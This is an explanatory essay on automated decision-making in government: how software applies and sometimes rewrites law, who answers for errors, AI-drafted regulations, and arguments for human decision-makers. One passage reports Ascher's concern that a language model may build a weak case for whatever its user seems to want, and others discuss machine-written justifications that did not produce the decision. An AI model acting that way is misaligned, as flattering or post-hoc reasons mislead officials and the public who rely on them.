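# Human decision-makers and moral accountability in automated public administration

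## How governments automate decisions, and what accountability means

Automated decision-making is the use of software to reach a decision about a person or a case, with or without human involvement. Tax offices, benefit agencies and traffic authorities have worked this way for decades because they handle thousands of similar cases and must apply the same law to each. Their software assesses tax returns, calculates benefits, issues speeding fines and picks out files for investigators.

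The debate about this practice centers on three questions. Are there decisions that only a human may make, and does this include making rules as well as applying them? Why do people accept mistakes in public decisions, and would they accept the same mistakes from a machine? When must somebody oversee the software, with the power to correct or stop it? Some of the arguments depend on what machines cannot yet do and so weaken as machines improve, while others would hold even if software decided every case better than the official it replaced.

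### Fixed rules, scores and language models

The simplest kind of automation is a program that follows "if A, then B" instructions. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills. The program checks whether the applicant qualifies, and no official needs to review the application. People write every step of such a program, so someone who can read it can explain why it produced a given result.

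An automated system keeps applying the rules people gave it, even after the law changes. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, job seekers must complete set activities to receive income support, and those who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can lose it. A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment, but the agencies did not update their "predominantly automated" system to match, iTnews reported in *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the national complaints body, investigated and described the problem in the subtitle of *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) as "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Between April 2022 and July 2024 the agencies unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people, some of whom had to find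 old documents to get their money back, according to the Shepparton News. The system has been idle since 2025 while the employment department tries to make it lawful again.

Statistical models use past cases to predict new ones. As Busuioc (2020) explains in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, developers give an algorithm many examples that pair inputs with outcomes. The algorithm calculates how much weight each feature should carry and uses those weights to predict the outcomes of new cases, so nobody writes the resulting rule. When setting bail or passing sentence, some American courts consult scores from such models that estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Police forces use similar models to decide where to send patrols, and Sales cites a count of 182 AI projects across the European Union that includes predictive policing. Busuioc points out that an error in these models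 can reinforce itself. If the model wrongly marks a district as high in crime, more officers go there and make more arrests, and those arrests enter the training data as evidence that the model was right.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text in reply to requests in ordinary language. The same European count includes chatbots on government websites, and Sales expects wider use inside offices, since a civil servant needs no technical training to type a question. He worries that chatbots may misread a query, give misleading information or fail to pass a complicated case to a person. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to other software and let it carry out a series of steps by itself, such as opening a file, checking a register, drafting a letter and sending it.

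### Who decides, and how much there is to decide

In an invented case, a city pays housing benefit to tenants whose household income is below 1,500 euros a month. The rules also allow the city to pay a tenant above the limit "in cases of special hardship". Ms Laine has an income of 1,560 euros and spends 300 euros a month on medicine for her son.

The decision on the income limit is rule-bound because the outcome follows from the rule once the facts are fixed. At 1,560 euros, the applicant does not qualify. The hardship clause gives the official discretion, the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes. She may find that the medicine amounts to special hardship and pay, or that it does not and refuse. Either way, she must consider the clause, and failure to do so is roughly what went wrong in Australia.

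Programmers can turn the income limit into software far more easily than the hardship clause. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) make the general point that law with an if/then structure translates readily into algorithms and decision trees, whereas some laws only list the interests an official must weigh. But even with an if/then rule, someone has to settle whether "income" includes a one-off insurance payment, and which month it counts toward.

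Automated systems also differ in how far a person takes part. If the city's software compares 1,560 with 1,500 and posts the refusal, the decision is solely automated, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. If the software recommends a decision on screen and an official formally makes it, it is decision support. Busuioc judged in 2020 that public bodies mostly used learning algorithms as support. Systems that apply fixed rules can decide most cases without an official. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands computers decided 77 per cent of child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, mainly files that the system had flagged as a fraud risk or, for child benefit, cross-border cases.

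The word "meaningfully" is important here. Bovens and Zouridis write that by the early 1980s a Dutch official who dealt with student grants was still responsible on paper for each application, but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) doubt that "fully automated" is a useful category. They argue that a person always controls the automation, and that a risk score that merely assists a criminal court may deserve more scrutiny than a machine that translates company news without supervision. They are right that the label is a poor guide to what is at stake, but it still matters to Ms Laine whether her file has been in front of someone able to say yes.

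### From the impersonal official to the system designer

The wish to remove the person from official decisions is much older than the computer. The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, wrote the best-known account of modern bureaucracy: officials work in a hierarchy, are appointed by a superior for their qualifications, follow written rules and stay neutral towards the public. Weber meant this as an "ideal type", a deliberately one-sided construct against which a researcher can measure what exists. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, warn against reading it as a description of real offices or as advice on how to run one.

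Officials in a pure bureaucracy discharge business "without regard for persons". Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation out of their work. This detachment can protect people, though to modern readers his description sounds like a complaint. The lord of older times acted from sympathy, favour and gratitude, so a subject with no claim on his favour had little to hope for. An official who disregards persons will not refuse Ms Laine because he dislikes her family.

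Weber stressed that "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stand behind every official act, which either brings a case under a norm or weighs ends against means. He did not conclude that an official is a kind of machine, and he noted that people angrily rejected the picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and puts out a verdict at the bottom. An official can assess Ms Laine's income by applying a norm alone, but must weigh ends against means to assess her hardship. Weber also foresaw a conflict between these two kinds of reasoning, in which people who care about justice for one particular person object to the cool matter-of-factness of the rules. He thought the poor especially gain little from merely formal equality.

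In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the name "street-level bureaucracies" to schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and similar agencies whose workers deal with citizens face to face and "have wide discretion over the dispensation of benefits". He argued that these workers' decisions, and the routines they adopt to cope with pressure, in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

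Bovens and Zouridis describe officials with wide discretion in the old Dutch office for student grants. These officials knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave young women less money than young men because women could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department once decided that a student could pay for his own education after seeing him arrive by car. It is hard to prevent such unfair decisions while keeping the personal contact, since the officials' discretion allowed both.

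Computers took that freedom away in stages. Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s with storing data and printing letters, and each step the office automated forced it to standardise the step before. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in forms and the computer decided; a person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. From the later 1990s, students began to enter their own data, the computers of different agencies exchanged information about them, and the clerks started to disappear too. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, staff design and maintain systems, run the organisation, or answer questions and objections, but do not handle ordinary cases.

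Traffic fines changed in the same way. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could later lower the fine or drop the matter. Then the legislature moved such offences from criminal to administrative law. A camera now photographs the number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Under the new law, the prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine if a driver proved that a road sign had been missing.

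Bovens and Zouridis grant that such a system resembles Weber's ideal bureaucracy, since no official can look out of the window to see who has come by car and let that affect the decision. They also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But they object that discretion has moved to designers, lawyers and programmers, who decide how to define vague terms and which exceptions to build in. Each of these choices settles thousands of cases at once. The designers of the student-grant system, for example, built into the algorithm an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that the administrative court later rejected.

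Bovens and Zouridis studied two Dutch agencies and limited their argument to large "decision-making factories", excluding teaching, nursing and most police work. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues added data analysts to the people who now hold discretion, but they also cited research by Jorna and Wagenaar that found officials still interpreting and choosing behind their screens, only less visibly. Either way, Ms Laine's prospects have changed. At the old counter, she might have met an official who knew about her son, or one who judged her by her clothes. In a system-level office, her claim was largely lost when someone designed the application form without a box for hardship.

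### Answering to someone

If a designer's choice can decide thousands of claims, someone should presumably have to answer for it. Politicians often use "accountability" to praise any conduct that is open and fair. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this virtue from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which one party can call another to account. The second meaning is more useful here because one can check whether such an arrangement exists.

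Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is therefore not enough, because it obliges no one in particular to read it or reply. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

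The Australian case illustrates these parts of accountability. The Ombudsman, acting as the forum, obtained information about the cancelled payments and judged the cancellations unlawful. The head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replied publicly in the *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, which committed the department to carrying out the recommendations and cited a legal review and a technical review that it had already commissioned. The secretary later had to explain to a Senate committee why the repair was taking so long. Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than sanctions because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone. A public finding that leads parliament to press the minister counts as a consequence.

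Busuioc says that software cannot be the actor, because algorithms are not conscious and responsibility lies with the people who build, buy and use them. A program can keep a log, and a language model can write a fluent justification, but a forum that wants to impose consequences still has to find a person or an organisation. When an official decides with the help of a model, Busuioc adds, the forum must examine both how the model reached its output and what the official did with it.

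Existing institutions may struggle with this. Sales explains that English public law developed around individual human officials who explain their decisions to a court. An official who cannot understand a model's output will have trouble defending it there. Loi and Spielkamp see another difficulty in that a person may have a right to an explanation from only some of those involved in a decision. For example, a public employee passed over for promotion may get an explanation from the personnel office that used the rating software, but have no right to one from the managers who pressed the office to rely on it. Similarly, Ms Laine can demand reasons from the benefits office but probably not from the firm that built its system.

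### Four kinds of responsibility

Having to answer for a decision is different from being responsible for it, and "responsible" has at least four senses. Suppose the city's software compares Ms Laine's income with the limit and recommends refusal. A caseworker approves the recommendation in a batch of two hundred. Nobody considers hardship, although anyone who had read about the medicine would have paid.

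Anyone or anything that helped cause the refusal is causally responsible for it. That includes the software, the designer who left out the hardship box, the manager who set the batch size and the caseworker who approved the refusal. Causal responsibility doesn't imply fault, so a program can have it just as a person can.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The caseworker must decide claims under the whole regulation, including the hardship clause. The head of the benefits office must make sure the software matches the law, even if she has never seen Ms Laine's file.

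Legal responsibility depends on whom the law makes liable, and for what. In this case, it would normally fall first on the city, which would have to make the decision again and pay any arrears, even if every employee followed instructions. Countries differ on whether an individual official also faces discipline or damages.

People are morally responsible for something when they are fitting targets of praise or blame for it, which depends on what they knew and could have done. The caseworker had seconds for each file and nothing on her screen about hardship, so blaming her seems harsh. Loi and Spielkamp describe a similar employee, poorly trained and short of time, whose explanation of why she relied on the software can be truthful and still unsatisfactory. A manager who had read complaints about the missing box and did not change the form would have far less excuse. If no one knew about the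 fault, and no one could reasonably have been expected to, there may be nobody to blame even though Ms Laine is still behind with the rent. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

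## Who may make the rules: legislation, software and AI drafting

The designer who left the hardship box off Ms Laine's form reduced the city's housing rules to the income limit for everyone who applied through that form. The designer probably did not mean to change the rules, and no elected councillor had voted for the change.

American law protects people in different ways from individual decisions and from general rules. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver had a right to be heard when the city taxed them on facts specific to each of them. In 1915 it refused a hearing to owners who faced an across-the-board tax, because when a rule covers many people, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it. Those owners were protected instead by their power to question the rule-makers and vote them out, or vote out the politicians who had appointed them. Citron (2008)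 argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems make general rules and decide individual cases in one step, and that the people affected lose both protections.

### From statutes to guidance

Legislatures cannot write every rule themselves, so they delegate some of the work. In 1935 the US Supreme Court struck down two delegations because Congress had set no meaningful limit on how the executive could use them. The Court has since accepted very loose limits and relied on procedure instead. An agency that wants to issue a regulation must usually publish a draft, invite comments, respond to them and explain the final version. The civil servants who write the regulation are unelected, but they work for a minister or agency head whom an elected politician can dismiss.

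A March 2026 letter from the Office of Representative Simon (2026) is an example of such questioning. Its signatories objected that the US Department of Transportation was about to rescind parts of its civil-rights regulations without asking the public for comment. They could address it to a particular person, Secretary Sean Duffy, who had to defend the decision or change it.

Internal guidance is further from the voters. American agencies can issue many interpretations and policy statements without public comment, on the theory that these do not bind anyone, but courts do not always accept the label. Citron cites a case in which an agency had followed its "policy statement" about 292 times out of 300, and the judges concluded that it had in fact adopted a rule. Some agencies also have internal controls on guidance. A final rule that the Department of Transportation (2026) issued in September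 sets procedures for reviewing and clearing its guidance documents. The case for accountable rule-makers therefore depends on how a text affects people, regardless of its title.

By that standard, software needs an accountable author at least as much as a regulation does. An official can often depart from a guideline when a case does not fit it. In Florida in 2005, however, eligibility workers could not make up for a missing option in the online application for public assistance. State law entitled relatives to apply on a child's behalf, but the application had no option for them, and there was no other way to apply.

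### Turning a statute into software

Programmers first have to define the statute's terms. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, give the example of a law limiting drivers to 35 kilometres per hour if they are in an industrial area and it is raining. In logical notation this is (P ∧ Q) → R, where P is being in an industrial area, Q is rain and R is a speed of no more than 35. A computer can work out everything that follows from P, Q and R without error. It can get P from a satellite location and R from a speed sensor, but someone must decide whether fine droplets hanging in the air count as rain.

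The same problem arises in the European regulation that limits how long lorry drivers may drive. The regulation never defines "driving", and the tachograph, the device that records a lorry's activity, registers only movement. Under the recording rules, one stationary minute between two minutes of driving counts as driving, but two stationary minutes count as rest. Joosten and Montoya García imagine a driver who drives for one minute, stops for two and drives for another, 135 times in a row. This driver spends nine hours in the cab, of which four and a half legally count as driving, and never takes the break that the regulation requires after that much driving.

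Programmers must also fill gaps in the regulation. It allows a driver to drive for ten hours in a day no more than twice a week, and a week runs from Monday to Sunday. But it does not specify which week the long day belongs to when a driver sets out on Sunday evening and completes ten hours on Monday morning. Different tachograph programs assign the day to different weeks and so, in the paper's words, "they implement different laws". Some programs even let the user choose the allocation that produces the smallest fine.

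Defaults are easier to overlook. The regulation requires tachographs to use Coordinated Universal Time, which includes occasional leap seconds. Joosten and Montoya García found that the recorders used Unix time, a computer standard that ignores leap seconds, and that the two clocks were 27 seconds apart. Because the software classifies each minute by the longest activity within it, moving the start of the minute can change the result. They describe an artificial five-hour pattern that counts entirely as rest on one clock and entirely as driving on the other. For real journeys, they cite a difference of around 8 per cent in recorded driving time. An engineer who chose Unix time because it was the usual standard probably did not see this as a legal decision.

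Colorado's benefits system shows how much can go wrong when programmers translate a whole body of law into software. State programmers entered the eligibility rules, and the contractor EDS built the software that applied them. According to Citron, the programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were in neither federal nor state law. A Denver newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but the programmers did not correct it until March 2007. The error rate in food-stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 per cent before the system's launch to 7.4 per cent a year later.

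Citron argues that these mistakes were legally new rules, whatever the programmers intended, because they determined in advance how large numbers of people would be treated. The state had therefore made rules without publishing them or inviting comment. This argument is less convincing for plain errors than for ambiguities in the statute. The cancer rule contradicted the statute, so public comment could not have made it lawful. But when a statute permits several readings, a programmer who picks one makes a choice that the legislature left to the agency. Citron points out that programmers have no authority to make that choice and usually lack the knowledge of policy that might excuse it.

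The choice is also hard for anyone else to discover. When someone requested the data model behind Texas's benefits system, the state refused because, it said, computer code was not public information. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the rules in government software as a "mashup" of legislation and departmental policy, in which the policy may override the law. She recommends that systems record the legal authority for each result. Such a record would have quickly exposed the Colorado cancer rule, which had no legal authority.

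Arkansas used to send nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed, then hired a software company to build an algorithm for the task. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, reports that the system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Software can also influence policy. In Massachusetts, information technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate, and Sales warns that governments may oversimplify a problem to make it suitable for a computer.

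### Who chooses the threshold

Setting a threshold requires a different kind of choice, because reading the statute more closely will not settle it. Suppose Ms Laine's city buys a model that scores housing-benefit claims for the risk of fraud. The city receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 (1 per cent) are fraudulent. Staff investigate every claim that scores above the threshold and suspend payment while they do so.

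| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged, out of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) |
| Honest claims flagged, out of 99,000 | 4,950 (5%) | 990 (1%) |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 15% | 38% |

If the city chooses threshold B over A, it misses 300 more frauds and spares 3,960 honest claimants an investigation, or 13.2 for each additional fraud missed. Whether that is worth it depends on how one compares the two harms. If a missed fraud costs the city 3,000 euros, A saves 900,000 euros more than B, or about 227 euros for each additional honest person investigated. A is therefore the better choice only if a wrongful investigation does less than 227 euros' worth of harm on average, and counting staff time for the 4,260 extra files would lower that limit. A tenant who misses a month's rent while her payment is suspended may well suffer more.

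A data analyst can calculate every number in the table, but her training doesn't qualify her to decide how many honest tenants the city should be willing to investigate to catch one cheat. The vendor has no authority to decide this either, although it will in effect have decided if it delivers the model with threshold A and nobody changes the setting. The head of the benefits office has a better claim to decide, provided that the council has given her power over fraud control and can question her about how she uses it. Still, a council that told her only to "prevent fraud" has not considered how many honest tenants may be investigated as a result.

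The council could, for example, rule that the office may flag no more than two honest claimants for each fraud it detects. It would not have to choose a threshold score, which the analysts would have to adjust whenever they retrained the model. Threshold A flags 5.5 honest claimants per fraud and would break this rule, while threshold B flags 1.65 and would meet it. The council could publish the limit without helping fraudsters much, since it does not reveal what raises a claimant's score.

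Elected politicians may not choose well, because missed frauds make headlines while honest people under investigation mostly suffer in private. Citron notes a similar imbalance in airport security, where officials will study the algorithm if a terrorist gets through but probably won't if it flags a four-year-old. The advantage of leaving the choice to the council is that the 3,960 people and their neighbours can vote against it.

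### Automation and the will of the legislature

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, is more hopeful, arguing that automation could make agencies more faithful to the legislature than they are now. Administrative law exists largely because people with delegated power misuse that power. Thousands of officials carry out a national programme, and some of them are lazy, pursue their own interests or become too close to the industries they regulate. Software, by contrast, pursues the objective its designers gave it. Coglianese hopes to eliminate behaviour like that of the Dutch officials who gave young women smaller grants because women could sew.

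In his second argument, Coglianese expects machine learning to create pressure for clearer statutes, perhaps more than American courts could create by reviving the limits they enforced in 1935. The courts require Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, but in practice they accept almost any phrase. A machine-learning system needs a goal stated in precise mathematical terms.

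His conditions are that the designers must be accountable to the public and the system's objectives must match the legislation. His argument is strong where the legislature has been precise, and one correction to the code can then reach every case at once. But if the legislature has set only a vague goal, such as "prevent fraud", somebody must still choose a number like 13.2, and the mathematics does not determine who. A designer with a deadline is more likely to choose it than a legislature that has moved on to other business.

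Coglianese also compares an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Coglianese thinks an agency could likewise justify a learning algorithm by testing its results. This works for the rates in the table, which the city can check by investigating a random sample of claims, but not for the choice between A and B, because there is no outside standard to test it against.

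### Governments that draft and repeal law with AI

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a presenter use Google's Gemini model to produce a proposed regulation. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft regulations this way. The presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One employee recalled that the document in the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation. By then the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

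Using Gemini to draft rules does not formally change who is accountable for them. The Secretary, or the head of one of the department's agencies, still has to sign each rule. Congress can question that official, the president can dismiss them, and a court can strike down the rule.

The same applies to repeal, which American law treats as a form of rule-making. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of these plans, describes a tool called SweetREX that could select regulations to repeal, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of public comments and write the final rule. The agency would decide whether to require human approval. If officials used the tool for every step, the system that wrote the proposal would also process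 the public's comments and write the reply.

A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, turned to AI drafting before Washington did. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously and the mayor signed it. Rosário revealed how he had written it only afterwards. Voters could hold him, his colleagues and the mayor to account in the usual way, but the other councillors had voted without knowing that ChatGPT had written the text.

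The United Arab Emirates made AI drafting a national policy in April 2025, when its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The government said AI would help write laws and propose amendments, and would speed up legislation by up to 70 per cent. The president signs federal laws after the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them. The partly elected Federal National Council can only advise. A human signature therefore gives residents little control over their laws, as was the case before the government used AI.

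In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system that had started as an assistant on a government website, as a "minister" for public procurement. Its announced task was to award public contracts without corruption, not to write rules. Diella would lose nothing if it were dismissed. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister, so he is the person parliament can question about a suspicious contract.

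### Whether a signature is enough

People adopted the text in Porto Alegre and would do so at the Department of Transportation, which is arguably all democracy has ever required. Politicians seldom write their own laws; civil servants, parliamentary drafters and sometimes lobbyists do it for them. A law gets its authority from the vote, and voters can punish those who voted for it. This argument is sound for a short ordinance about water meters, which each councillor could read in a few minutes. Rosário was still at fault for not disclosing the AI drafting, since his colleagues might have read the text differently had they known.

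A long federal regulation is different because it must come with reasons. The agency uses the preamble to explain its choice and respond to the public's comments, though the presenter at the Department of Transportation reportedly called most of what goes into the preambles of its regulations "word salad". As Citron explains, American courts judge an agency on the reasons it recorded when it acted, and do not accept better ones that it thinks of later. If officials choose a policy and a model then writes the justification, the record contains reasons on which nobody acted, even if those reasons are excellent. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, makes the related point that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking".

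In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) compares a language model to a junior employee whose work a manager must check. He would rule out using a model for tasks that take as much effort to check as to do. For example, a lawyer can verify that a regulation is consistent with one court decision, but can hardly verify a model's conclusion that it is consistent with all of them. Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts, because a model may build a weak case for whatever its user seems to want.

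Some of Ascher's worries are about factual mistakes, which should matter less as models improve. Better models will not ease his concern about reviewers' time in the same way, because an agency that can produce a draft in 20 minutes can produce more drafts than its staff can read. He therefore proposes that agencies generate no more than people can review. The Department of Transportation was moving in the opposite direction, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

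Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that good results are not enough to make people accept such power as rightful. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge. People also need to see that a recognised institution made the rules, to receive reasons they can follow and to have a real chance to challenge the outcome. A signature meets only the first of these needs. But Abiri is describing what people believe, and people can trust a system more than it deserves. If Albanians came to trust Diella more than their politicians, the system would be legitimate in his sense, but they would still have no way to hold it accountable for a bad contract.

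Adopting a regulation should therefore require more than the power to sign it. One practical test would be whether the signatory can explain, without the model's help, why the regulation contains a particular clause and what alternatives the department rejected. Few ministers could do this for every page of a long regulation, but at present they can ask the civil servant who wrote it. If Gemini wrote the clause and an overworked employee only proofread it, the minister may find nobody in the department who can explain it.

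## Must a human apply the law? The arguments

Even if Ms Laine's council had debated every clause of its housing rules and could explain them all, it might use software to apply them to her, and she might still want a person to do it. A right to a human decision would require a human being to make certain decisions about a person. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anything justifies such a right.

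Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people take part in every machine decision, since they choose the data, the model and the goal. Supporters of the right must therefore want human judgement specifically after the machine has classified someone. One of his examples, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who did not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the error until one person made the effort to look into the result.

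Taylor may have needed a person only because the machine was wrong, in which case a better machine would have served her just as well. Or the state may have owed her a person's judgement even if the machine had been right. We can separate these claims by imagining software that reaches the lawful result more often than the best caseworker in the city, because only some arguments for human officials would still hold.

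### Accuracy and missing facts

The simplest argument for human officials would fail. Its premises would be that the state owes people decisions as accurate as it can reasonably make them, and that officials decide more accurately than machines. Researchers can check the second premise task by task, and Huq thinks it is usually false where a machine has plenty of past cases to learn from. One study he cites estimated that if a model rather than judges had decided which domestic-violence defendants to release, the share of repeat offenders would have fallen from 20 to 10 per cent. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a model that located defective water pipes, and the people who then chose where to look had a far lower hit rate.

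A more persuasive argument is that an official can consider facts that the software has no field for. Ms Laine could tell an official about her son's medicine, which is not in the database, so an official should review the refusal. Huq replies that new facts matter only if the law allows them to count. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, fixes in advance which facts count, whereas a standard, such as "drive reasonably", does not. The medicine could therefore decide the case only under the hardship clause, which is a standard.

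Huq also replies that reviewers make mistakes too. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding on judges. Huq treats the guidelines as a very simple algorithm that judges could now override. The differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer is accurate enough, as an invented example shows. A city's software refuses 1,000 tenants' claims, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of the wrongly refused tenants appeal, and so do 200 whom the software refused correctly. A reviewer who gets 90 per cent of appeals right will correct 27 errors and make 20 new ones. One who gets 80 per cent right will correct 24 and make 40, which leaves more errors than before. The other 20 wrongly refused tenants do not appeal. Huq expects wealth,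 knowledge and social class to predict who appeals.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a tenant does twice as much harm as wrongly paying one, even the weaker reviewer does more good than harm. Still, Huq is right that correcting the system would often help more people than reviewing single cases. A box for medical costs on the application form would help the 20 tenants who never appealed. The argument from missing facts is therefore mostly an argument for better forms and data, and it weakens as the software improves.

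### Each case on its own facts

Reuben Binns, who studies the regulation of computing, uses the term "individual justice" for the idea that an authority should judge each case on its own facts. The argument for a human official is that a person must decide because people are entitled to have the state judge them by their own circumstances, and a statistical model bases its output on what happened to others with similar records. The intuition is common. In interviews and experiments that Binns and colleagues published in 2018, some people thought it unfair in itself to base an important decision on past data.

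Huq answers that officials generalise too. An experienced caseworker who thinks "I know this type of claim" is also relying on other people's records, with less data and a worse memory than an algorithm. An algorithm can take in as many facts about an individual as an official can. Huq adds that general treatment is not always unjust, citing a military draft that applies to everyone alike.

Huq sees some merit in a narrower version of the argument. Suppose his laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. From another room, he can reasonably guess that it is blue now, while a friend walking past can see that it is. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, he was unlucky, but she may have a problem with her eyesight, because only her belief depended on what the screen actually showed. Huq thinks this difference may matter when the state holds people responsible for something they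 did, because punishment based on group statistics gives nobody a reason to behave well. It matters less for predictions, which most of the government systems he discusses make.

A city that suspends a tenant's payment because fraud is common in her district is guessing about her. It should check her bank statements instead. But software can check bank statements, and a hurried official can rely on the district's reputation. This version of the argument therefore calls for evidence about the individual, whether a person or software collects it.

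Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, illustrates the remaining disagreement with a rule many drivers learn, "do not swerve for squirrels". The rule is a bad one for kangaroos, but where kangaroos are rare, a machine that cannot recognise them may still be safer than a person who can but who swerves for squirrels. On this view, a benefits office could accept a few wrong refusals in unusual cases in exchange for fewer mistakes in ordinary ones.

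Ms Laine's case is unusual, but the law still requires the office to consider the hardship clause, even if that is slow and expensive. Good average results do not excuse the office from doing so. This part of the argument from individual justice would therefore hold however much average accuracy improved, although it leaves open who or what should consider the clause.

### Reasons and explanations

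Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations from the institutions that hold power over them to look after their own interests. This supports requiring human officials only if officials can give the necessary explanations and machines cannot.

According to Cox, people are asking for an "aligned" explanation, in which the reasons an authority gives to justify a decision are the ones that produced it. Suppose the city tells Ms Laine that it refused her because of her income, when the model gave most weight to her postcode. She may challenge the income figure and still lose. She cannot tell what would change the decision next time, and a neighbour with the same income may have been paid.

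Modern learning systems can fail to give an aligned explanation in two ways. First, their rules may be so numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. Another program can summarise the rules in simpler terms, but only approximately. Second, someone may be able to state the rule, but nobody can see why it should bear on the decision. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, mentions a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and was usually right, but relied on whether there was snow in the picture.

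Engineers may solve these technical problems. A harder problem arises when a machine writes text to support a decision it reached in some other way. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed that an AI judge would be acceptable if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. He thinks the result matters, not the process. Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in producing the decision a kind of fool's gold. Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) opposes AI judges. Cox places it in the same family of arguments, which hold that a judge owes the parties a kind of explanation that machines are unfit to give.

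This objection would apply even to a machine that was always right, but not to every machine. For example, the program that compares Ms Laine's income with 1,500 euros refuses her for exactly the reason it prints in the letter.

The usual reply is that human decisions often come without reasons too. Huq mentions police stops in the street and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. Cox gives a more surprising reply, which applies even to conscientious judges who understand their own thinking. It rests on what philosophers call normative uncertainty, in which someone knows all the facts but is still unsure what they ought to do.

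In the invented case of *Primo v. Turner*, an empty self-driving car is heading out of control towards a crowded junction. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into it and makes it turn right, knowing that it will hit a cyclist, Primo. This saves the crowd but injures Primo, who sues. Judge Mann knows two theories of the law. Under the first, Turner must pay, because nobody may use another person's body as a means of saving others. Under the second, public necessity is a complete defence. By the standards of each theory, the other's result is an obvious and serious mistake, and the judge thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct.

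Cox argues that when both theories are equally likely to be right and the stakes are equal, it is rational for the judge to toss a coin. But he cannot say so in his opinion. He knows that both theories reject a coin toss as a ground for deciding the case, so an opinion that mentioned it would be wrong whichever theory is true. He therefore writes an opinion that confidently sets out the theory that won the toss, giving respectable reasons that did not decide the case.

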